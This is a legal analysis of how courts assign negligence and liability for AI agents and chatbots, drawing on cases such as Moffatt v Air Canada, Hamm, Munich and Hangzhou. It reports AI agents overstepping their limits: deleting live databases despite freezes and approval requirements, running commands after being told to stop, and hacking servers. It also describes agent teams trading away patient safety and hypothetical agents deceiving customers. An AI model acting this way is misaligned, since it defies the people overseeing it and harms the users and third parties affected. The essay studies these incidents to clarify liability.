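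An approval step requires a person to agree before the agent goes on. It has to be part of software that the agent can't bypass, because the agent may not follow an instruction to wait for approval. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. This happened nine months before the PocketOS incident, during a freeze on changes, and the agent had been told not to proceed without human approval. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a reply to a text message.

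A confirmation of that kind would probably have saved the PocketOS database, but only if the person receiving it had understood the request. The agent's command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, with nothing to show that it held production data. An engineer expecting a small fix in staging could easily have approved it. Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, which is one of the first things a court would want to know.

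Monitoring is too slow to stop a nine-second deletion, unless an alarm goes off at an earlier step, such as the agent opening unrelated files in search of a token. It works better against errors that repeat. If 5% of a hotel's refunds are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. If only 1 in 500 is wrong, the same sample has an 11% chance.

Finally, a deployer that learns of a fault has to suspend the agent or remove the permission that made the harm possible, and then look for earlier damage. Carrying on unchanged is hard to defend once the risk is known. Crane lists several earlier failures of Cursor's safeguards, including an agent that kept running commands after its user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". If PocketOS knew of these failures before April, that knowledge weakens its claim that it could reasonably rely on the safeguards.

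Companies sometimes hesitate to fix a fault because the fix may look like an admission. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence. A claimant therefore couldn't use Railway's new 48-hour delay to prove that the old design was careless.

### Weighing the cost of a precaution

No deployer can take every possible precaution, so courts need some way to decide which ones were worth taking. The best-known method comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo. The attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was on board to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate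 precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless when

B < P × L

The court found the owner partly at fault and reduced its compensation. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, the right side of the formula should include only the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

Suppose a company's agent makes 2,000 irreversible payments a year, sends 1 in 500 to the wrong recipient, and loses €100,000 each time. The expected loss is

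2,000 × 1/500 × €100,000 = €400,000 a year

Having a person review every payment costs €10 per payment, or €20,000 a year. If the reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they prevent €320,000 of losses, 16 times what the review costs. The review would break even if they caught only 5%. On these figures, a company that left out the review would be careless.

The company can reach this conclusion without a precise error rate, which it is unlikely to have. An 80% effective review would still pay for itself unless the agent made fewer than one mistake in 8,000 payments.

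The formula also shows when to stop adding precautions. After the first review, €80,000 of expected loss remains. A second reviewer who caught 80% of the remaining errors would prevent €64,000 of that loss for another €20,000. A third, equally effective reviewer would also cost €20,000 but prevent only €12,800. If the second reviewer tended to miss the same errors as the first and caught only 20% of those remaining, the second review would prevent €16,000, which is also less than it would cost.

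Not every action is worth reviewing. If a mistaken payment cost €100 instead of €100,000, a €10 review would prevent an average loss of only 16 cents. Likewise, an agent should stop to ask a question only when the expected loss this would prevent is greater than the cost of asking.

Judges rarely do this arithmetic. The Third Restatement, the American summary of tort law, lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main factors in deciding whether someone was careless. English courts weigh similar factors without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the street outside the ground. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in roughly thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent.

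The formula also depends on accurate numbers. L has to include losses to customers and strangers, and B has to include wages, delay and any benefits given up. Many people object to putting any price on injury or death. For financial losses, a court will find an estimate the deployer wrote down before launch more persuasive than one its lawyers produce after the accident.

### How many errors human reviewers catch

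The 80% in the example is optimistic. At a wage of €30 an hour, €10 pays for 20 minutes of attention to each payment. An employee who clicks "approve" after five seconds costs about four cents per payment, and the company has no reason to expect that employee to catch most errors.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading payment requests is a different task, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 499 requests may well look less carefully at the 500th.

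People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) calls this automation bias and describes it as a growing problem with agents in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

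Those results don't give a catch rate for payments, but they do give a range of plausible figures to try in the example:

| Errors caught | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €20,000 | €20,000 | €380,000 |
| 20% | €80,000 | €20,000 | €320,000 |
| 46% | €184,000 | €20,000 | €216,000 |
| 80% | €320,000 | €20,000 | €80,000 |

Even at 20%, the review prevents losses worth four times its cost, so leaving it out would be careless. But €320,000 of expected loss would remain. If the company could have prevented much of that loss cheaply, for example by holding large payments for a day, a court could find it negligent even though it had reviewed every payment.

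A deployer can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the requests. If the reviewers catch 40 out of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. A company that plants them only during a test may therefore overestimate how well its staff perform the rest of the year.

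### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A company might hope to avoid these problems by having agents check each other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. They compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model, giving both the same task.

In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up for savings. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for a separate part of the software.

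The teams generally gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A deployer therefore can't tell how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

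Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the software. Teams of Mythos Preview agents ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, and were less likely to try to fix it when they discovered that it was missing patients. Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and attempted a fix.

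This is reasonable evidence for the explanation, though not proof. The adjustment is statistical, another AI model labelled the agents' behaviour, and the same three behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

The most reliable remedy combined safety requirements, which the manager wrote down before dividing up the work, with one agent responsible for the safety of the finished system and authorized to change any part of it. Peer review didn't reliably help, even when the reviewing agents were instructed to look for safety problems across the whole system. Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

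The study tested only Claude models, and all the reviewers were AI agents, so it doesn't show how human staff would behave. But the companies in the PocketOS incident had a similar problem. PocketOS relied on Cursor's safeguards and Railway's backups, while Railway's API accepted any command that came with a valid token. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected". A deployer can reduce this risk by putting one employee in charge of everything from the agent's permissions to the backups, with authority to switch the agent off.

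### Industry custom and official guidance

Following industry practice doesn't always protect a deployer accused of carelessness, though deployers often offer it as a defense. Hand rejected that defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the barge case. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because radios were cheap and useful. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting them.

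Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but the court makes the final decision. Even if most software companies leave powerful tokens where their coding agents can read them, a court could call the practice careless, because moving a token takes almost no effort. A deployer with unusual practices may likewise be able to show that they were sensible. Custom is also harder to prove for agents than for tugs, because the technology and the ways businesses use it change within months.

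Official guidance can show that a precaution was known and practical, though it doesn't bind a court unless a statute makes it binding. It is stronger evidence if it appeared before the harm, was meant for businesses like the defendant's and is specific enough to follow.

Singapore's IMDA first published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework, which is unusual in being written for agents, recommends human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, regular audits of whether human oversight still works, and a clear division of responsibilities within the company and with its suppliers. A summary on the legal website Mondaq adds that companies should give agents the least access they need and make approval requests easy to understand, with enough context to judge them. A request showing only a volume number,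 like the one in the PocketOS command, would not give nearly enough context. An American court wouldn't treat Singapore's framework as the local standard, but a claimant could use it to show that these precautions were known three months before the deletion.

Older guidance on computer security is sometimes more useful because it is more precise. Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, publishes a set of basic measures called the Essential Eight, which include regular backups and limits on administrators' privileges. Its second maturity level prevents even administrators from changing or deleting backups unless managing backups is their job. At PocketOS, a token meant for web domains could delete the database and the backups stored with it.

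The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, covers more of the deployer's work in less detail. It recommends that organisations decide whether a system should go into use, test it in conditions like those it will face, and make someone responsible for shutting it down if it misbehaves. The framework is voluntary, and so general that most deployers could claim to have followed it, so a claimant would find it easier to prove that a deployer had departed from the Australian rule on backups.

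A deployer can follow guidance and still be careless. A hotel advised to require approval for "high-stakes" actions must work out from its own error rates and losses whether a €300 refund is one of them.

### Professionals who misuse AI or fail to use it

Custom protects doctors, lawyers and other professionals more than it protected the tug owner. Under the English case of *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that *Bolam* will remain the central test when clinicians use AI. The taskforce itself wrote that reasonable care depends on the profession, the task and the situation, and that courts will need expert evidence of what a reasonable professional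 would have done.

The taskforce also gave examples of careless use. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists failing to investigate a system before using it, understand its limits, test it for the task or tell clients about it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* adds choosing an unsuitable model and not checking its output for hallucinations. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the taskforce's view that a professional who does not oversee an AI system's output at all is likely to be negligent, and that a solicitor who puts confidential information into an insecure system is highly likely to have breached their duty to the client.

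Professionals may also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use a reasonably priced system that is highly effective at finding tumours. Other examples are an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud in a very large set of similar transactions, and a solicitor who doesn't advise a client to consider AI for reviewing large volumes of documents.

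The radiologist's case resembles that of the tug without a radio, but the radiologist has a better defence. If a responsible body of radiologists still reads scans without AI, and can give logical reasons for doing so, *Bolam* protects those who do the same. The defence weakens as the evidence for the AI system improves, because ignoring the system becomes harder to justify.

Avoiding one of the two kinds of negligence can increase the risk of the other. Suppose an AI system finds 95% of tumours and a radiologist working alone finds 85%. A radiologist who overrules the system whenever they disagree loses much of its benefit, but one who accepts every result without looking isn't exercising oversight. A court would probably ask how the radiologist dealt with disagreements and whether competent colleagues would have supported that approach. Clyde & Co advise clinicians to record why they used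 the tool, what they typed into it and why they agreed with its answer. A clinician who reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong may not be liable at all.

The taskforce's statement isn't binding, although Legal Futures notes that English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The statement treats AI as a tool that professionals use, which fits software that drafts a letter for a solicitor to read. If an agent sends the letter itself, the solicitor can't correct the advice before the client receives it, so the firm would have to require a check before the agent can send the letter.

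## Whether the agent's words and acts count as the deployer's

A deployer that is sued may argue that the AI, not the deployer, gave the customer false information or made the cancellation. A court that accepted this argument would not need to ask whether the deployer's precautions were good enough. A Canadian tribunal and a German higher court have rejected it in cases where a business's own website chatbot misinformed people. German courts have also mostly rejected it for Google's AI answers, but a Chinese court dismissed a claim against the company behind a general-purpose chatbot.

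All of these cases concern false statements, so a court hearing a case about an agent that deleted a record or spent money will have to reason from them by analogy.

### A business's own chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page stating that the airline gave no bereavement refunds after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

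British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. In its reasons, which the law blog barnoldlaw reproduces, the tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, the tort of carelessly making a false statement on which someone reasonably relies. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply.

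The decision, though famous, is weak authority on language models. A small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended the case poorly, relying on contract terms that it never produced. Gluckstein (2024), in *AI Negligence*, reports that an Air Canada spokesperson later said the chatbot predated generative AI and large language models. If so, a person probably wrote the false sentence, as with a mistake on a web page, whereas a language model composes sentences that nobody wrote.

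The tribunal also said little about what Air Canada did wrong. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but as Gluckstein notes, it had no evidence about the chatbot's programming. That comes close to treating the error itself as proof of carelessness. The case would have been harder to decide if Air Canada had shown that it tested the chatbot for months.

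The Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, decided a case about Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment clinic whose chatbot falsely gave its doctors specialist titles. Nobody had written the chatbot's answers in advance. Neither of the clinic's two managing directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", has completed specialist training. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot three plain questions about their titles. It answered all three wrongly, twice with titles that don't exist, and offered each time to book an appointment.

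According to the OLG Hamm judgment, a consumer association sent the clinic a warning letter. The clinic immediately switched the chatbot off, then had it reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally about specialists and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". But it refused to sign a penalty-backed promise not to repeat the statements, so the association sued under unfair competition law, which forbids businesses to mislead consumers about their qualifications.

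The clinic, Aesthetify, argued that its chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided to make the statements. It also argued that an outside firm had built the chatbot and had given it only the clinic's own texts, which were accurate. The court held that these points would not help the clinic even if they were true. It relied on a 2021 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about a program that drafted contracts from customers' answers. The federal court had treated the drafting as the company's own act, although no employee looked at the individual contracts. Similarly, the clinic had chosen to put a chatbot on its site and could set limits on its answers.

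The court acknowledged the main difference between the two programs, which is that the older one may have assembled passages people had written beforehand, while the chatbot generated its own. The reasoning still holds because it rests on the clinic's decision to use the chatbot and its power to restrict it, regardless of who or what wrote the words.

The court also treated the quick repair as proof that the clinic had been in control all along. In the United States, Rule 407 bars claimants from using later repairs to prove negligence, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the same argument. It lets a claimant use a repair to prove control if the defendant disputes it, so a deployer that blames an autonomous agent may make its own repairs admissible as evidence of control.

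The court ordered the clinic to stop making the three statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay the association €260 for the warning letter. It left open whether a business is responsible for falsehoods that a user provokes with leading questions. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment of 12 May 2026 was not yet final in June. The court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question of who is responsible for a chatbot was new.

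DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Canadian and German cases as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) expects Swiss courts to reach much the same result as the court in Hamm. Both are probably right about a chatbot that describes the company's own services, but the question is harder for a chatbot that will talk about anything.

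### A service that answers questions about anything

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above its search results. In January 2026, someone typed the name of a Munich publishing house and accepted Google's suggestion to add the German word for "scam". The overview began with "Yes" and associated the publisher with subscription traps and other dubious practices. It had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publisher.

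The publisher and its subsidiary asked for an injunction, and in LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the regional court banned eight of the ten statements that the publisher had challenged. The court applied a rule that protects a company's reputation and allows an injunction against whoever directly causes the harm, even without fault. In Germany, search engines normally have to act on other people's content only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court refused to extend this defence to the overview because Google's system had written it in its own words, organised it under its own headings, added advice on what to do, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained.

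The court's argument about remedies is especially strong. The publisher couldn't have sued the websites, because they had never accused it of anything. If Google had not been liable either, the publisher might have had no remedy against a false accusation that thousands of people could read. Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a summary that users had to check every time would be of little use, and that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the listener could have looked up the truth.

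TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* points out that the ruling came in preliminary proceedings, so a full trial could still reach a different result. The court also observed that, even if Google had to check an overview only after a complaint, the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form without getting the text checked. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google announced it would appeal and described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors".

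Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in LG Berlin II (2026). A company from a perfume and cosmetics group had objected to AI answers that named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* presents the ruling as contradicting the Munich judgment. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues, more convincingly, that the two are compatible. The Berlin court had to decide a trademark question, whether Google had used the brands to advertise its own goods. The perfume answers also closely followed the pages they linked to, whereas the Munich overview invented an accusation.

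Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* describes a newer decision that follows Munich, an order of 24 September 2026 from the regional court in Aachen. Google's AI Mode, a chat-style version of search, had attributed criminal proceedings for sexual coercion to a doctor when they concerned another man. Google refused the doctor's request to delete the claim. The court granted an injunction without hearing Google first, and suggested that Google could have checked the claim by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That would be a poor check on its own, because models often repeat the same error when asked again, as the SimpleQA tests showed.

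The Chinese case began when a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and got wrong information about a campus. When the user corrected it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised RMB 100,000 in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, claiming RMB 9,999 from the company that had developed and ran the chatbot. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) bases its account of the result on the court's notice of 29 December 2025, because the court had not published the full judgment.

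The court dismissed the whole claim. It held that the promise did not bind the company because an AI system is not a person and can't intend anything in law. It also found that the chatbot was not the company's representative or messenger, and that no evidence showed the company had used it to convey a decision to pay compensation. In the court's view, a user also could not reasonably rely on such a promise from a system that generates text by probability.

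The court required proof of fault to hold the company liable for the wrong information. It found that the company had taken reasonable care by using the industry's usual measures to improve accuracy and putting warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. The court added that a provider can't check every answer to unpredictable questions on every subject, but said it would expect more of services for healthcare or counselling. The user also hadn't shown any actual loss. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concludes that Chinese courts will judge providers by their conduct and won't hold them liable for errors alone.

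### Why the outcomes differ

| Decision | Law applied | Fault required | Result | Warnings and chances to check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt*, Canada, 2024 | Negligent misrepresentation | Yes | C$650.88 in damages | No warning; a link to the correct rule did not help the airline | Air Canada said it would comply; not binding on other courts |
| Hamm, Germany, 12 May 2026 | Unfair competition | No | Injunction, plus €260 for the warning letter | Court rejected the argument that users distrust chatbots | Not final in June 2026; appeal allowed |
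| Munich, Germany, 28 May 2026 | Protection of a company's reputation | No | Preliminary injunction | Links to sources did not excuse the false statements | Google announced an appeal |
| Hangzhou, China, 2025 | General tort law | Yes | Claim dismissed | Prominent warnings helped to show reasonable care | Final |

Much of the difference comes from what the claimants asked for. An injunction only orders a business to stop, so German courts can grant one without finding that anyone was careless. A patient who had chosen Aesthetify because of the false titles and sued for damages in tort or under unfair competition law would generally have to prove intent or negligence. In a German contract claim, the law presumes fault and the business has to disprove it. The Hamm judgment therefore doesn't establish that a deployer must pay damages for every hallucination. The Hangzhou user sought compensation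 but had lost no money, so a negligence claim on those facts would have failed in Canada too.

The type of service also matters. A hotel's chatbot mostly gets questions about that hotel, and the hotel knows the answers. The hotel can list the likely questions and test the chatbot on each. The company in Hangzhou could not do that for every campus of every university. Most deployers are in the hotel's position, so the Chinese decision should reassure them less than its result suggests. The Munich court did demand checking from a general service, but only of a limited kind, which Google could have done by comparing its summary with the source pages.

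Warnings mattered most in the Hangzhou case, where the court treated them as part of reasonable care. The Hamm court had to decide whether the chatbot's answers would mislead consumers. It found no evidence that people generally distrust chatbots, and thought that many trust computers more than they trust people. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its site if it had expected patients to disbelieve it. A hotel that displays "answers may be wrong" next to "book now" has the same difficulty, because it asks guests to rely on the chatbot while telling them not to.

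How the business displays a warning may also matter. TCI Law reports that Google currently puts a note in small grey type at the end of each overview, and doubts that this is conspicuous enough to restore the search engine's usual defence. A hotel would do better to show the approved refund terms beside the chatbot's answer, so that the guest sees the correct rule.

### Why an agent is not like an employee

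Suppose a hotel receptionist carelessly tells a guest that a non-refundable booking is refundable. The hotel has to pay for the guest's loss even if it chose, trained and supervised the receptionist well. This is vicarious liability, which makes one person legally responsible for another's wrong. It typically applies to employers, who profit from their employees' work and can insure against the losses it causes.

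Vicarious liability doesn't fit an agent, even one that does the receptionist's job, because it requires a wrongdoer other than the employer, and only a person can owe a duty or commit a tort. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 therefore rules it out for AI systems, as Stevens & Bolton report. In American law, the Third Restatement of Agency, a summary of the law on people who act for others, likewise treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated.

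If the receptionist makes the mistake, the guest has to prove that the receptionist was careless, but if the agent makes it, the guest has to prove that the hotel was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent. A hotel that did all three properly may owe nothing in negligence. Replacing staff with agents could therefore reduce a business's liability even if the number of mistakes stayed the same.

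Two other rules narrow the gap. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, such as a receptionist who forwards an agent's answer without reading it. Some duties are also non-delegable, meaning whoever owes them remains responsible even after giving the work to someone else. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* reports the taskforce's view that an organisation that uses an AI tool to perform such a duty stays liable for harm from a defect in the tool, though it may recover part of the cost from the tool's developer.

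The taskforce identifies a more direct basis for liability for false statements. A business may be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf, or if it states or implies that what the chatbot says is true. Slaughter and May explain that a company's website may itself imply that the company has authorised the information and tools on it. An English court would then probably treat the chatbot's statements as the company's own. Someone who merely passes on a text and labels it as AI output, without knowing whether it is true, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy.

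On this approach, an English court would probably agree with the Canadian tribunal that Air Canada is responsible for what its chatbot says, but it might need more evidence before finding the airline negligent. The taskforce suggests that a court should look for carelessness in the human decisions that allowed the false statement, such as those about design, testing and deployment. A hotel that let its chatbot answer questions about refunds without ever testing it on them would probably be found negligent, while one whose chatbot gave a wrong answer despite thorough testing might not be.

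The law firm Shoosmiths advises organisations to tell users that the chatbot is an AI, that it may be wrong and that its views are not the organisation's. In English law, such a warning gives some protection. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a bank gave a careless credit reference "without responsibility", and those words protected it from liability. But the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts disregard a business's disclaimer if it is unreasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house. A general warning is unlikely to protect a hotel if its chatbot is the only practical way to ask about a refund.

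A claimant in defamation also has to connect the words with a person, by showing who published them. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce thinks a business could be liable if someone reviewed the text before it appeared, or if the business used AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its work.

### California's statute

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the claimant. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The word "used" brings in deployers as well as developers. The definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which easily includes a booking agent.

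The section removes one defence and creates no new liability. A guest who sues a Californian hotel must still prove every element of negligence, and a hotel that took reasonable care can still win. The section also expressly allows any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or whether someone else was partly at fault. The hotel could argue that nobody could have anticipated what the agent did, or that the system provider's faulty software was to blame.

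The same facts may support both a forbidden argument and a permitted one. Suppose the agent cancelled a wedding party's rooms after misreading a note that the hotel had no reason to think confusing. The hotel may not argue that it escapes liability because the agent acted on its own, but it may use that fact as part of its evidence that a reasonable hotel would not have foreseen the misreading. Judges will have to decide when a defendant's description of an agent's independence becomes the forbidden defence. The section's main effect will probably be to block the argument that Air Canada tried, which had little chance of success anyway.

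### Contracts that software makes

In the Hangzhou case, a chatbot promised compensation that the company had never considered. The court relied on the lack of any evidence that the company had used the chatbot to convey its intentions. That reasoning offers little help to a business that uses an agent to conclude contracts, such as a hotel whose agent sells rooms, because the business uses the agent to make offers.

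Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a statute adopted by most American states, two parties' software can form a contract even if no human knew of it or reviewed its terms. Common law courts also judge agreement by what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood. If a hotel's agent offers a room for €120 and the guest accepts, the hotel can't escape the contract by showing that no employee had that price in mind.

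A deployer may not be bound by an agent's pricing mistake if the customer knew about it. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a Singapore company accidentally advertised laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and a group of buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. The company's system confirmed the orders automatically. The Court of Appeal held that the contracts were void because the buyers knew the price was a mistake. A guest who books a €900 suite for €9, knowing that the agent has dropped two zeros, probably couldn't enforce the booking for the same reason.

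*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) concerned whose knowledge counts when software trades on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with an automatic program. After an oversight by Quoine, part of its system stopped receiving market prices, and few orders remained on the exchange. Quoine's software then forced some customers who had traded with borrowed money to buy the currency ether at whatever price was available. B2C2's program was offering ether at about 250 times the market price, because its programmer had set an extreme default price for when market data was missing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

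Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake and that B2C2 must have known of the mistake. A computer program has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the Court of Appeal looked to the programmer. It asked whether the programmer, at any time from writing the program up to the trades, had known that its offers would only ever be accepted by mistake and had meant to take advantage of this. The majority found that he hadn't. He had set the default mainly to protect B2C2 if the data failed. Quoine had therefore broken its contract, under which completed trades were final. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

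The majority's test suited B2C2's program, which was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Its author had chosen the price, so a court could sensibly ask why. A language-model agent has no author who made that kind of choice. Suppose a guest's travel agent software finds the €9 suite, notes in its written reasoning that the price must be an error, and books at once. The developer never thought about hotel prices, and the guest was asleep. The guest might keep the bargain under the majority's approach, because no relevant person knew of the mistake. The hotel would have a good chance of cancelling under Mance's approach, because any reasonable person would have spotted the error.

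### Torts and crimes that require intent

Contract disputes can often be decided without knowing what anyone was thinking, but some wrongs, such as deceit, depend on it. Under *Derry v Peek* (1889), a speaker commits deceit only if they know their statement is false, do not believe it, or do not care whether it is true. According to Freshfields, the taskforce applies this rule to chatbots in the ordinary way, so deceit could arise only if the developer or user intended the AI to produce the false statement, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended somebody to act on it.

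Suppose a hotel's agent tells guests that only one room is left when forty are empty, because such messages tend to produce bookings. A receptionist who did this knowingly would commit deceit, and the hotel would be vicariously liable. If the agent does it and no one at the hotel knows, there is no deceit. The hotel's position changes once a manager learns of the false statements from the logs and chooses to let them continue because sales have gone up.

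A guest in England can sometimes claim damages without proving deceit. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business whose false statement led someone into a contract with it must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A hotel would find this hard to prove for a sentence that no employee had read, though it could point to its booking database and its tests. Damages under the Act can also be as wide as in deceit. In *Royscot Trust v Rogerson* (1991), the Court of Appeal held that they include unforeseeable losses, though later judges have questioned the decision. Deceit still matters because it doesn't require a contract with the person who made the statement, and because the victim's carelessness doesn't reduce the damages.

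The gap is wider in criminal law. When Alice's assistant hacked into the cloud provider's servers to sign her up for a class, it did something that would be a crime for a human assistant. Under England's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to gain access to a computer and know that the access is unauthorised. Neither Alice nor anyone at Y, the company that supplied the agent, knew about the hack. Nobody can prosecute the agent, although its written reasoning would be damning evidence against a human employee.

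There is no such gap when a human being has the required intent. If Alice had told the agent to break into the servers, it would have been her tool, and she would be guilty much as if she had used any other program. But carelessness isn't enough for this offence, so a company that ignored clear signs of danger might owe damages in negligence without having committed a crime. A human being's state of mind matters in civil cases too. In Ramakrishnan's example, a model defrauds a stranger to keep a business profitable. The victim probably has no claim in negligence, and has none in deceit unless a human being had the required state of mind.

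### Judging agents by objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems lack intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards, as it does in negligence, where a defendant's good intentions are no excuse. Where a rule requires intent, a court could treat the system as if it intended the reasonably foreseeable results of what it did. Liability would fall on the people and companies that design and use the system.

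They also argue that a business should not owe a lower duty of care because it has replaced a person with an AI agent. This principle addresses the gap that vicarious liability leaves. If a hotel would have to pay for a receptionist's careless statement about refunds, it should pay when its agent makes the same statement, and the guest should not have to investigate how the hotel tested its software. The principle is attractive because the guest's loss is the same in both cases and the hotel chose whether to use a person or an agent.

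It is less clear what a court should compare the agent with. A tired hotel receptionist might misquote the refund terms once in 500 conversations. An agent might do so only once in 5,000, but occasionally make a mistake that no receptionist would, such as cancelling a wedding because the couple pay by invoice. If the court compares each mistake with what a careful person would have done, the hotel is liable for the cancellation even though the agent makes fewer mistakes overall. The couple get nothing if the court compares average error rates instead, even though the mistake would have embarrassed any employee.

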